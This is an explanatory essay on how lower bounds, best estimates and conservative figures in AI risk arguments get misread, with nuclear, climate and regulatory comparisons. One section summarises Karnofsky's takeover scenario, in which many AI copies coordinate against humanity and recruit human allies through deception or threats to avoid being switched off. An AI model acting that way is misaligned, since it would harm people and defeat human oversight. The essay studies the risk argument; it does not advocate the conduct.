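# Conservative bounding arguments in AI risk and how audiences misread them

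## Lower bounds, upper bounds and best estimates

A bounding argument draws its conclusion from a limit on a quantity rather than an estimate of it. Engineers use such arguments to show that a reactor is safe. People who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) use them to show that a danger is large enough to act on. They usually grant the skeptic a few assumptions, such as slow progress or careful developers, and argue that the chance of catastrophe is still at least a certain size. Listeners can easily mistake that minimum for the speaker's own estimate of the risk.

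A *lower bound* is a value that the speaker claims the true quantity does not fall below, as in "the risk is at least 5%". An *upper bound* is a value that the speaker claims it does not exceed. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes an example of both. In 2023 an interviewer guessed that the probability of an AI disaster was "more than 10 percent and less than 90 percent", and Jan Leike, a prominent researcher on making AI systems do what people intend, replied that he would probably give the same range. That range doesn't show what odds Leike would bet at, so a reader who took the midpoint, 50%, as his estimate would be guessing.

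A bound must also apply to a definite quantity. On the same page, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI from human feedback, gives a 20% probability that most humans die within ten years of the building of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete. He gives a 46% probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in some way within the same period. If a speaker says only that "the risk" is at least 30%, listeners can't tell which outcome she means, and by Christiano's estimates the claim is true only of the second.

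A *best estimate* is the value the speaker thinks most accurate, not deliberately raised or lowered. Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide by a group of British nuclear operators, notes that the term can mean the mean (the sum of the values divided by their number), the median (the value with half of the others above it and half below) or the mode (the most frequent value). These three are the same when values cluster evenly around a single peak, but differ when a few values are very large.

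The best-known survey figures on AI risk differ depending on whether one reports the median or the mean. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered that version of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean was higher because a minority gave much higher probabilities. A journalist could accurately report either figure from the same answers.

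A number is not a best estimate just because its author calls it one. The Safety Case Forum describes a nuclear licensee that routinely calculated both worst-case and best-estimate radiation doses, which differed by a factor of around 200. When the licensee reviewed its work, it found that many of the assumptions behind the "best estimate" were also pessimistic.

### A speaker who believes 30% and says "at least 5%"

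A speaker whose best estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe is 30% might address an audience that doubts the whole subject. She argues that the risk is at least 5% rather than defending her own estimate, because she thinks a 1% risk is enough to justify action. Even if her argument is sound, some listeners go home believing that 5% is her best estimate.

Her 1% is an *action threshold*, the level of risk above which a given action is worth taking. In the simplest case, a precaution costs C and would certainly prevent a loss L that otherwise happens with probability p. It pays for itself on average when p × L > C, or equivalently when p > C/L. A precaution that costs a hundredth as much as the catastrophe has a threshold of 1%. If it would work only half the time, the threshold doubles to 2%.

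To get to 5%, she may have relied on *concessions*, which are assumptions she grants for the sake of argument but does not believe. For example, she might grant that AI progress is about to slow down, although she expects the opposite. The *expected case* is what the audience thinks she believes will probably happen. When the subject is itself a probability, the expected case is the figure the audience would attribute to her if asked afterwards. Here her best estimate is 30%, but for some of the audience the expected case is 5%.

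The gap between a lower bound and a best estimate matters for some actions and not others. Suppose a researcher argues that the risk is at least 5%, though her best estimate is 30%. She might support mandatory safety testing if the risk is above 1%, and a halt to all development if it is above 20%. The 5% bound is enough to justify testing, but she supports a halt only because of her 30% estimate. A listener who mistakes 5% for her best estimate will wrongly conclude that she opposes a halt.

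Some speakers have thresholds so low that this problem hardly arises. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies argues on its website that "even a probability as low as 5 percent" of killing everyone on the planet should cause extreme alarm, and is far above the level that would justify shutting down the whole field of AI at once. The book's title leaves little doubt that its authors' own figure is much higher. But a reader who mistakes 5% for their estimate still has a reason to support the shutdown, because 5% is well above their threshold for it.

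There is a wrinkle in the 30%. A catastrophe happens or it does not, so her 30% cannot be an average over many catastrophes. It can be an average over her own uncertainty. Suppose she gives 60% of her confidence to a picture of AI development in which the risk is 10%, and the other 40% to a picture in which it is 60%. Her overall probability is then the mean:

0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 60% = 30%

The median and the mode are both 10%. She needs the mean for decisions, because it is the chance of catastrophe given her uncertainty about which picture is right. From here on, her "30%" is a mean. The Safety Case Forum also prefers the mean for lopsided quantities, since it takes the extreme values into account. The risk is at least 5% on both of her pictures. If she had given a little weight to another picture, with a risk of 1%, her mean might have stayed close to 30%, but she could no longer have claimed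 that the risk is at least 5% whichever picture is correct.

### The two directions of "conservative"

People often call her 5% conservative, which causes further confusion. A conservative figure is one its author has deliberately adjusted up or down, and nuclear engineers and AI risk advocates adjust in opposite directions.

An engineer trying to show that a plant is safe overstates the hazard. In the Safety Case Forum's example, the best estimate of a worker's radiation dose in an accident is 15 millisieverts (mSv, a unit of dose), while the conservative estimate is 60 mSv. If the limit were 100 mSv, the engineer could stop there, because the plant would pass even at the higher dose. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Deterministic Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* describes the same approach. The analyst chooses parameter values unfavorable to the plant and checks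 that it still meets its limits. Nuclear analysts now rarely use this method in its pure form.

The AI risk advocate wants to show that action is warranted, and so understates the hazard. Even if the risk were only 5%, it would exceed the 1% threshold. Put side by side, with x for the true value, the two arguments have the same form:

- The engineer finds an upper bound U that lies below the limit L, so x ≤ U < L.
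- The advocate finds a lower bound B that lies above the threshold T, so x ≥ B > T.

Both of them argue "even if", and neither needs to know x. This makes the method attractive, but it is also why both leave the best estimate unstated. Someone given only "60 mSv" or "at least 5%" cannot recover the best estimates of 15 mSv and 30%. The gap between the bound and the best estimate can become enormous when an analyst multiplies several conservative inputs together (compounded conservatism).

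Climate scientists use "conservative" as the AI advocate does. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues define caution as erring on the side of less alarming predictions, and argue that climate scientists tend to do this. In one of their examples, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) predicted in 2001 that sea level would rise by an average of less than 2 millimeters a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimeters a year between 1993 and 2006. Brysse and colleagues would call that prediction conservative. A nuclear engineer who heard the word without the numbers would think the IPCC had exaggerated the rise.

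Whether a conservative estimate is high or low depends on what the speaker wants to prove, and only loosely on the field. An AI company that had to show that a new model was safe to release would be in the engineer's position, so its conservative estimate of the risk should be high. Because the word "conservative" doesn't indicate the direction, it helps to check each time whether the author has erred high or low.

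### Bounds, low guesses and softened claims

So far the speaker's 5% has been a true bound, because she claims that the risk is no lower and has an argument for that. Two other speakers could give the same number without making that claim. The first is giving a low guess. He picked 5% from the low end of what he finds plausible and thinks the truth is probably higher, but he has no argument that rules out 2%. The second is making a softened claim. She privately believes 30% but says 5% because 30% would sound rude or unhinged in that company.

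Nuclear analysts distinguish precisely between a bound and a shaded guess. *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2013), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, separates conservative analyses from bounding ones. Its example is the probability that a plant operator makes a mistake. A conservative analysis may set this to a value that the true probability is unlikely to exceed, while a bounding analysis sets it to 1.0, the highest possible probability. The corresponding lower bound is zero, but "the risk is at least 0%" is always true and therefore uninformative. Any lower bound above zero needs an argument, and is only as reliable as that argument's premises.

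Past data alone seldom supply such a lower or upper bound. The Safety Case Forum gives figures for the radioactivity of 10,000 consignments of waste. The mean was 0.3 gigabecquerels (GBq), and 99% of the consignments were at or below 3.4 GBq, but the highest to date held 29 GBq. Nothing in the records rules out a consignment of 40 GBq, so 29 is not an upper bound, though it is easy to mistake it for one.

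We can distinguish the three kinds of 5% by how new evidence would affect each. If good evidence showed that the true risk is 2%, it would refute the lower bound. Equally good evidence for 40% would be consistent with the bound but would show that the low guess was a poor one. The speaker who softened her claim may well be relieved by the evidence for 40%, because she could then say what she had thought all along.

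Real estimates can be hard to classify as lower bounds, upper bounds or best estimates. In its 2007 report, the IPCC projected a sea level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 meters by 2100, leaving out any rapid future change in the flow of the polar ice sheets because it did not trust the models of such change. According to Brysse and colleagues, the IPCC considered presenting the result as a probable lower bound but instead published the range with caveats. Critics objected that this made the expected rise look smaller than it was likely to be, and individual scientists soon produced estimates of up to two meters. The projection resembled a lower bound because it omitted a potentially large contribution, but it was not labeled as one, so a reader could understandably have taken 0.59 meters for the most the IPCC expected.

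The same researchers also found evidence that scientists had softened their claims. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told them in 2009 that for many of the IPCC's scenarios scientists' best guesses "were actually worse than those in the report". He attributed this to a fear of crying wolf. That fear had a precedent in 1992, when NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring, a warm late winter prevented it, and newspapers accused the agency of spreading panic. Shanklin's statement is one man's account of his colleagues' private opinions, so it cannot show how common the practice was. But it does describe a softened claim rather than a bound, because the published figures were presented as the scientists' judgment, without any argument that the truth could not be milder.

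Nate Soares objects to this sort of softening in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of AI catastrophe. He wants people to say what they actually believe about the dangers, "loudly and often". This advice fits a speaker who hides her 30% estimate out of embarrassment. It less clearly fits one who says "at least 5%" because she can prove 5% but not 30%.

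TechSpot quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, as putting the chance that AI takes over at 10 to 20%, "just a wild guess". But in 2024 he said his personal estimate of the risk was more than 50%. He has explained that the lower figure takes account of the people who disagree with him. He may have softened it out of deference to colleagues, or it could equally be a best estimate, since moving toward the opinions of informed peers is a reasonable way to form a view. A listener who hears only the lower figure won't know that his personal estimate is higher.

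A speaker whose best estimate is 30% but who says "at least 5%" needs to know when the lower bound will persuade people who would have rejected her best estimate, and when they will mistake it for that estimate. It may persuade a listener to support safety testing but leave him with the wrong idea of what she believes. This is not always his fault, because people ordinarily assume that a speaker would make a stronger claim if she could do so truthfully (the quantity inference). Her "at least 5%" therefore gives him some reason to think that 5% is about as high as she would go.

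## What a lower bound can prove

The advocate's argument is valid. If the true risk x is at least her bound B, and B is above the threshold T, then x is above T (x ≥ B > T). A skeptic who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject a premise. He can dispute T, for example by arguing that the precaution costs more than she thinks or would often fail, or he can dispute B.

B is usually the weaker of the two because it rests on her concessions. These yield a lower bound only if each one lowers the result and all of them could be true together. The final figure must also be one that the true value can't fall below, not just a low guess.

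### When concessions fail to give a bound

Suppose an advocate estimates a 30% risk of catastrophe by multiplying two probabilities: an 80% chance that very powerful AI arrives within twenty years, and a 37.5% chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. A skeptic tells her that progress is about to slow down. She grants this, halves the first probability to 40%, and says the risk is still at least 15%.

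But slower progress also leaves more time to prepare. If the extra years would cut the second probability to 10%, the risk under the skeptic's assumption of slow progress is only 4%, and she was wrong to tell him that it is at least 15% even if he is right. She adjusted one probability for slower progress but forgot that slower progress also changes the other.

Slow progress might even raise the risk, because a slowdown at the leading companies could give more careless ones time to catch up. If that pushed the second probability to 80%, the risk in the slow world would be 32%, above her original estimate. Assuming slow progress would then not be a concession, and a figure calculated from it could not serve as a lower bound.

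*Understanding Relative Risk* (El-Shanawany, 2014) describes a version of this problem in nuclear engineering. A system has two independent safety barriers, each of which fails one time in 1,000 when needed on the best estimate and one time in 100 on the conservative estimate. With both barriers working, the system fails one time in a million on the best estimate and one time in 10,000 on the conservative one. Taking one barrier out of service for maintenance raises the chance of failure by a factor of 1,000 on the best estimate, but only by a factor of 100 on the conservative one. If maintenance takes twelve hours a year, those hours account for 58% of the year's risk on the best estimate and 12% on the conservative one.

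So the pessimistic inputs overstate the total risk, as the engineer intended, but understate the share that comes from maintenance. An AI advocate can make the corresponding mistake. If she grants that developers are careful, she lowers her estimate of the total risk from AI but raises the share she attributes to thieves who steal a model. If she then claims that at least a third of the risk comes from theft, her concession has made that claim less cautious.

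Concessions can also contradict one another. One skeptic thinks AI will never be capable of original research, while another thinks AI will do the safety research for us. Either claim, if true, would make a catastrophe less likely, so an advocate might grant both and insist that the risk is still at least 5%. She has then assumed that AI both can and cannot do research. The probability of a catastrophe given two assumptions is the probability that a catastrophe occurs and both assumptions hold, divided by the probability that both assumptions hold. Here both probabilities are zero, so the result is undefined and any figure she gives is meaningless.

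She would do better to bound each factor separately. If one factor is at least 0.5 whatever happens and another is at least 0.4, their product is at least 0.2. If the two can never reach their lowest values together, this bound is still valid but lower than it needs to be.

Finally, the true value may lie below the stated lower bound. People often take a lower bound from the bottom of an expert's stated range, and experts tend to make their ranges too narrow. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, measured this overconfidence in the history of physical measurements, in national population projections and in forecasts for the US energy sector.

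A doubtful bound can still be good enough to act on. If our speaker is only 80% sure that the risk is at least 5%, her mean estimate is at least 0.8 × 5% = 4%, even if she assumes the risk is otherwise zero. To reach a 1% threshold for acting, she needs to be only 20% sure, because her bound is five times the threshold. With a bound of 1.2%, she would need to be about 83% sure.

### Whether to act and how much to do

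A bound above the threshold is enough when the only choice is whether to act. The US Environmental Protection Agency relies on this when it studies people's exposure to pollutants. According to its *Exposure Assessment Tools by Tiers and Types*, an assessor can begin with simple equations and conservative assumptions, which here overstate the exposure, and refine the result only if it isn't good enough for its purpose. If even the overstated exposure is harmless, the assessor can rule it out as a concern.

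A lower bound alone cannot settle most decisions about AI, because governments and companies also have to decide how much to spend and what to give up. A measure that removed the whole risk would be worth at most the probability of the catastrophe times the loss, which is six times as much at 30% as at 5%.

We can calculate the loss from basing a budget on the bound. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, and each round of safety work costs $500 billion and halves the remaining risk. A round is then worth buying as long as the remaining risk is above 1%, which matches the speaker's threshold. At 1%, halving the risk removes half a percentage point, which is worth $500 billion.

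A government that takes 5% as the risk buys three rounds, expecting them to cut the risk to about 0.6%, and then stops. If the true risk was 30%, three rounds cut it only to 3.75%, almost four times the threshold. Two more rounds would have cost $1 trillion and reduced the expected loss by about $2.8 trillion, so the government loses about $1.8 trillion in expectation by treating the lower bound as an estimate.

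The numbers are invented, and the assumption of halving limits how much the government underspends. Because each round achieves less than the one before, a risk six times as high justifies only five rounds instead of three. If returns fell more slowly, the government would underspend by more.

Comparing dangers is harder still. Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), criticized American regulators for deliberately overstating the cancer risk from chemicals. In one of their examples, substance A is really twice as dangerous as substance B, but regulators overestimate the risk from A by a factor of two and the risk from B by a factor of ten. B looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, so officials control the wrong substance more strictly.

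Lower bounds can reverse priorities in the same way. Suppose the true risk from AI is 30%, but the people warning about it make every concession they can think of and argue for at least 5%. The true risk from engineered pandemics is 10%, and the people warning about that concede less and argue for at least 8%. An official who compares the two bounds will put pandemics first.

The EPA considers a conservative first pass suitable for setting priorities, among other uses. That is reasonable if every estimate is off by about the same factor, but Nichols and Zeckhauser doubt that uniform rules can ensure this. For instance, a rule that assessors must always use data from the most sensitive animal exaggerates the risk more for a chemical tested on many species than for one tested on two.

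Nichols and Zeckhauser want regulators to use the mean instead, and they illustrate why with a choice between two chemicals. A year's exposure to chemical A carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of cancer. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000. Someone who compares the worst cases will choose A. But B's mean risk is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is half of A's.

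Someone who compared the lower bounds would choose B, because its lower bound is zero. That is the right choice, but only by luck. If B had a 50% chance of being dangerous instead of 5%, its mean risk would be five times A's, but its lower bound would still be zero.

### Compounded conservatism

An argument about AI risk often has several premises that must all be true for the catastrophe to happen. If there are six of them, and each has a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, the probability that all six hold is

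0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26, or 26%.

Suppose the advocate now concedes a little on each one and uses 0.6 instead. The result is

0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047, or 4.7%.

By reducing the probability of each premise by a quarter, she has reduced the probability of the conclusion by more than four fifths. The resulting 4.7% is still above a 1% threshold, but it is a poor guide to what she believes.

The same arithmetic applies when inputs are shaded upward. Nichols and Zeckhauser note that doubling each of five independent factors makes a risk estimate 32 times the expected one, and the Safety Case Forum gives an example where three pessimistic inputs multiply an estimated radiation dose by a thousand. Nichols and Zeckhauser also report a real analysis of a dry-cleaning fluid that used only two alternative values for each of three factors. The highest estimate of the fluid's cancer risk was 35,000 times the lowest.

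Multiplying several conservative inputs gives a result that is more extreme, in percentile terms, than any of them. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) examines a risk that is the product of several independent inputs. If an analyst uses the same high percentile for each input, the product lies at a higher percentile of the risk than the one she chose. By symmetry, if she uses the same low percentile for each, the product lies at a lower one.

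For one common case there is a simple formula. Suppose the argument multiplies n independent factors, each of them *lognormal*, which means that the logarithm of the factor follows a bell curve. Suppose also that all the bell curves are equally wide. The advocate uses the 5th percentile of every factor, the value that the factor has only a 5% chance of falling below. The product then lies at the percentile

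Φ(−1.645√n).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a quantity following the standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below z. Since Φ(−1.645) is 5%, the result for a single factor is the 5th percentile, as it should be.

The √n appears because independent errors partly cancel. Multiplying factors means adding their logarithms. Each logarithm is 1.645 standard deviations below its median, so the sum is n × 1.645 of those standard deviations below its own median. But the sum's standard deviation is only √n times that of each logarithm, so the sum is √n × 1.645 of its own standard deviations below its median.

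| Number of factors | Standard deviations below the middle | Chance that the true product is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 5% |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1% |
| 3 | 2.85 | 0.2% |
| 6 | 4.03 | 0.003% |

An advocate who meant to leave a one in twenty chance that the bound is too high has left a chance of about one in 450 with three factors, and about one in 36,000 with six. Jamali (2015), in *Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses*, warns that analysts who aim for reasonable conservatism can reach extreme conservatism faster than experts would guess.

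The wider the curves, the further the bound falls in absolute terms. If the 5th percentile of each of six factors is half its median, the advocate's product is 1/64 (1.6%) of the median product, while the true 5th percentile of the product is about 18% of the median. She could have claimed a bound nearly twelve times as high and still had a 95% chance of being right.

The formula overstates the problem if the factors are correlated, and in arguments about AI they usually are. Someone who underestimates how quickly AI is improving may set several premises too low at once. If the logarithms of the six factors have pairwise correlations of 0.5, the chance that the true product is lower rises from 0.003% to about 1.6%. If they are perfectly correlated, there is no compounding and the chance returns to 5%. The lognormal distribution is also only an approximation for probabilities, because it allows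 values above 1.

The Safety Case Forum's remedy is to use conservative values for about two inputs and means for the rest. An AI advocate could similarly use conservative values only for the premises her audience disputes. If she lowers two of the six premises to 0.6 and keeps the other four at 0.8, she gets about 15%, instead of the 4.7% she gets by lowering all six. But 15% is not a lower bound for a listener who also doubts the other four.

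EPA staff took a similar position when they reviewed the agency's methods. Critics had complained that combining upper-end values gives unreasonable estimates of risk. The staff generally disagreed, saying that assessors mix upper-end values with typical ones, so the result falls toward the high end of the risks people actually face. The dispute is partly about how many inputs assessors set conservatively in practice. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, an article about the federal program that cleans up hazardous waste sites, argues that the agency's guidelines lead to far stricter cleanups than its own criteria for acceptable risk require.

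The practical danger for an advocate is that her bound drops below the threshold. Ten premises at 0.8 each give a bound of 11%, but at 0.6 each they give 0.6%. Her argument then no longer shows that the risk is above 1%, but it doesn't show that the risk is below 1% either, since "at least 0.6%" is consistent with 11% or 50%. A skeptic who replies that even she puts the risk at only 0.6% is mistaking her lower bound for an estimate.

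### The dispute over multiplying premises

Some people who worry about AI object to multiplying the probabilities of a long list of premises. Eliezer Yudkowsky's main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and, according to *Multiple stage fallacy*, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which comes to less than 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump about 75%, and he won the nomination.

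Yudkowsky thinks people who reason this way make three mistakes. They fail to imagine how much they would have learned by the time the early stages had succeeded, so they set the probabilities for the later stages too low. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so they can bring the product as close to zero as they like by listing more stages.

These mistakes do less harm to a lower bound than to a best estimate. Silver's argument gave an upper bound, because it allowed at best 50% per stage, and a single neglected route or underrated stage can make an upper bound too low. If an advocate argues that the risk is *at least* the product of her premises' probabilities, her bound still holds when there are other routes to catastrophe or her later premises are likelier than she allowed, because both make the true risk higher. Her bound can fail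 only if she has set a probability too high, as in the case where slower progress left more time to prepare.

Philosophers of religion have argued over the same point. Alvin Plantinga assessed a historical case for Christian doctrine by multiplying a chain of probabilities, most of them around 0.8 or 0.9, and got 0.35. Swinburne, in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, replied that the doctrine might be true even if some links in the chain were false, so its probability is "equal to or greater than" 0.35. Plantinga had acknowledged this, Swinburne says, but took it no further, so in effect he treated a lower bound as an estimate.

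There is a good reply to Yudkowsky's objection, though. An overall estimate implies probabilities for the parts of a claim even if nobody writes them down. If a catastrophe requires six things to happen, anyone who puts it at 80% is committed to an average of about 96% for each, given the ones before. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith laid out his report on AI takeover as a list of premises with probabilities, so readers who disagree with him can say which premises or probabilities they dispute, and they have much more to argue with than if he had given a single overall number.

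Some commenters on Yudkowsky's post also objected to the word "fallacy" because it lets people dismiss any estimate built from stages without showing that the author made one of the three mistakes. One commenter quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, who recalled that its best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. This recollection is not a test of the method, but it counts against the idea that the method is doomed.

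An average of 96% is not necessarily overconfident either. Swinburne imagines drawing 90 widgets at random from a batch of 100 and finding that all of them are red. A probability of 0.9 that the whole batch is red then seems reasonable. This requires the probability that each of the remaining ten is red, given that all the earlier ones were, to average more than 98%. Probabilities that high are justified when the steps support one another closely. A reader of a six-step argument about AI has to examine the steps to find out whether they do.

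## AI risk arguments that grant the skeptic's assumptions

Few published arguments about AI risk end in a figure like "at least 5%". More often, the author grants a common skeptical belief, such as that AI will never be much smarter than people, and argues that there is still cause for alarm. To judge such an argument, a reader must identify which quantity, if any, the author has bounded and which premises a skeptic can still reject.

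### Hundreds of millions of human-level AIs

Some people dismiss the idea of an AI takeover because they don't believe in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AI only ever reaches roughly human ability. He argues that it could still defeat humanity because there could be so many copies of it and their number could grow so quickly. By "defeat" he means kill, enslave or confine everyone.

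The argument depends on the fact that developing an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used in training could then run the system for

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

which is about 300 million years. Its owner could instead run 300 million copies for one year each. That is over 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky considers this only a starting point, since the copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on it.

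He takes his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, and says that its central assumptions would give an even larger number. But 300 million is not a lower bound on the number of copies, because his changes to the two inputs have opposite effects. His low figure for the computing power used in training reduces the number of copies, but his figure for the computing power needed to run each copy is about a tenth of the report's central estimate, which multiplies the number by ten. Combining his training figure with the report's central estimate for running a copy gives only about 30 million copies. That is still more than ten times the size of the US armed forces, so his point still holds.

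The probability of a takeover is the probability that AI systems work together to try to overthrow humanity, multiplied by the probability that they succeed if they try. Karnofsky argues only about the second, so he does not give a lower bound on the risk. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" humans consistently build AI systems that coordinate against them, and leaves the reasons for later posts. A skeptic who thinks the chance of this is one in a million can accept all his arithmetic and still ignore the risk.

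Karnofsky thinks that readers who accept his conclusion should be worried even before they hear why AI might attack. Humanity has few things that could end civilization if they "tried", and he thinks anyone who builds one should have to explain why it wouldn't be dangerous. This is a reasonable view about who bears the burden of proof, but it leaves open how likely AI is to attack.

A skeptic can also question whether the copies would win. One objection is that people could switch off the servers. Karnofsky replies that the AIs could recruit human allies, by deception or threats if necessary, and rent servers through them. Another objection is that AI systems belonging to rival companies could keep one another in check. He replies that rivalry wouldn't help if the AIs coordinated against humans, as he asked readers to suppose.

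At least one sympathetic reader credited Karnofsky with a larger claim than he made. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined*, a forum post, thanks him for making the case "to a skeptical audience that AI poses an existential risk", but he had argued only that AI could win if it attacked. The title of an interview with him, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* by Wiblin and Harris (2023), is less likely to mislead in one respect. It continues "even if they're no smarter than humans", so people who read only the title can see that he doesn't necessarily expect AI to stop at human level.

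### A 1% chance of superintelligence

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell asks skeptics for less. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, gives what he calls an "ultra-minimal" argument:

- Humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later, and reasonable uncertainty allows at least a 1% chance that this happens within five years.
- We can't be confident that humanity would long survive it.
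- Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, people could gradually lose control of their future.
- We should not neglect credible near-term risks of this kind, and a 1% chance of developing such a technology within a decade is enough to make the risk credible.

He concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions. He leaves open which precautions, because he is addressing people who say the subject isn't worth discussing.

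Chappell's 1% is the chance that superintelligence arrives, but it is easy to misread as the chance of a catastrophe. If superintelligence had a 10% chance of destroying humanity, a 1% chance of its arrival would imply a 0.1% risk of extinction from superintelligence. His principle for action doesn't need a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe, since it applies to any technology with a 1% chance of arriving that we can't be confident of surviving. His argument doesn't contain such a bound either, because he never puts a number on "can't be confident".

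A commenter called fergusq objected that Chappell had not shown the 1% figure to be true. The commenter argued that superintelligence could arrive in any of a great many decades, so the chance for a particular decade starts far below 1%, and only evidence can raise it. In addition, fergusq thought there was almost no such evidence, because language models lack abilities that general intelligence requires, such as noticing what they can't do and efficiently learning it.

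Chappell answered that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a period when AI is making extraordinary progress and a fair number of experts think it may be near. He proposed imagining a list of the 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence, and said it would be incredible to deny that the present belongs on it. If superintelligence will follow directly from one of those periods, and each is equally likely, then the chance that it will follow from ours is 1%. But fergusq doubts that superintelligence will follow directly from the present period, believing that today's methods lead somewhere else.

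Another commenter, David Mathers, tried a rougher calculation. He started with a 25% chance of human-level AI within a century, which averages 2.5% per decade. He then divided that by five, to be cautious about the next decade, and got 0.5%. Mathers thinks even 0.5% is worth worrying about, though it is lower than the 1% in Chappell's premise.

Waiting will do little to show whether the 1% figure is right, so it has to rest on argument. Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in the same discussion that if ten years pass without superintelligence, someone who gave it a 2% chance and someone who gave it a 0.002% chance can both claim to have been right.

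Two weeks before Chappell's post, the philosopher David Thorstad criticized this style of argument in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025). He objects to answering a demand for evidence by saying that the disputed claim deserves at least a small probability, and that a small probability is enough. He argues that anyone could defend a far-fetched claim the same way, such as the claim that everyone in the future will be tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, to which he would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Competing claims about the far future can't all have a 1% chance, because there are too many of them.

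One of Thorstad's examples was an earlier essay by Chappell about the value of the far future. Chappell replied that he was only explaining how expected value works, and that his numbers were illustrations for readers whose starting assumptions are close to his. That is a fair defense of the earlier essay, but it doesn't apply to the minimal argument, which uses the 1% as a premise.

So fergusq is right that the 1% is unproved, and it is closer to a low guess than to a lower bound. But it isn't arbitrary like the Christmas carols, since large companies are openly trying to build such systems and many specialists take the prospect seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave each of 24 AI risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030, even if governments and organizations made pragmatic efforts to prevent them. The risks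 included unemployment and environmental harm, so these figures don't measure the chance of extinction or of superintelligence. They suggest that a skeptic whose figure is far below 1% disagrees with many people who have studied AI, and needs to explain why.

A skeptic can also accept the 1% estimate and reject the conclusion. fergusq argued that AI safety already receives plenty of attention, and that nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that does not exist. This dispute is about the action threshold, and arguing for a higher risk would not resolve it without also showing that the precautions work.

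Chappell's own view seems fairly close to his modest premise. In *X-Risk Agnosticism* he writes that he generally assumes the odds of a global catastrophe this century are "pretty low", though he is highly uncertain. A reader who inferred from the minimal argument that he doesn't expect disaster would be right.

### Government cost-benefit analysis

Longtermists, who are especially concerned with the long-run future, often argue that extinction would be terrible because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Many people reject that premise. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley show how much of the case for preventing catastrophes remains without it. They apply the cost-benefit methods that US agencies already use for things like road safety, and count only American lives.

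They start from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%,

or about 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of under 9 billion. The average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

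They then propose a set of measures, including better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in four steps:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by at least 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
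2. Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost by more than half. Several assumptions were chosen to understate this margin. The calculation leaves out foreigners and smaller disasters, uses the highest discount rate that the government's guidance calls for, and places all the costs at the start.

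Shulman and Thornley's "at least 17%" is not a true lower bound, however, because they have not lowered the estimate of risk for the skeptic's benefit. They use Ord's actual estimates, and he worries about these dangers more than most people do. They also assume that every full-scale nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, although Shulman thinks a deadly nuclear winter is less likely than some of the research they cite suggests.

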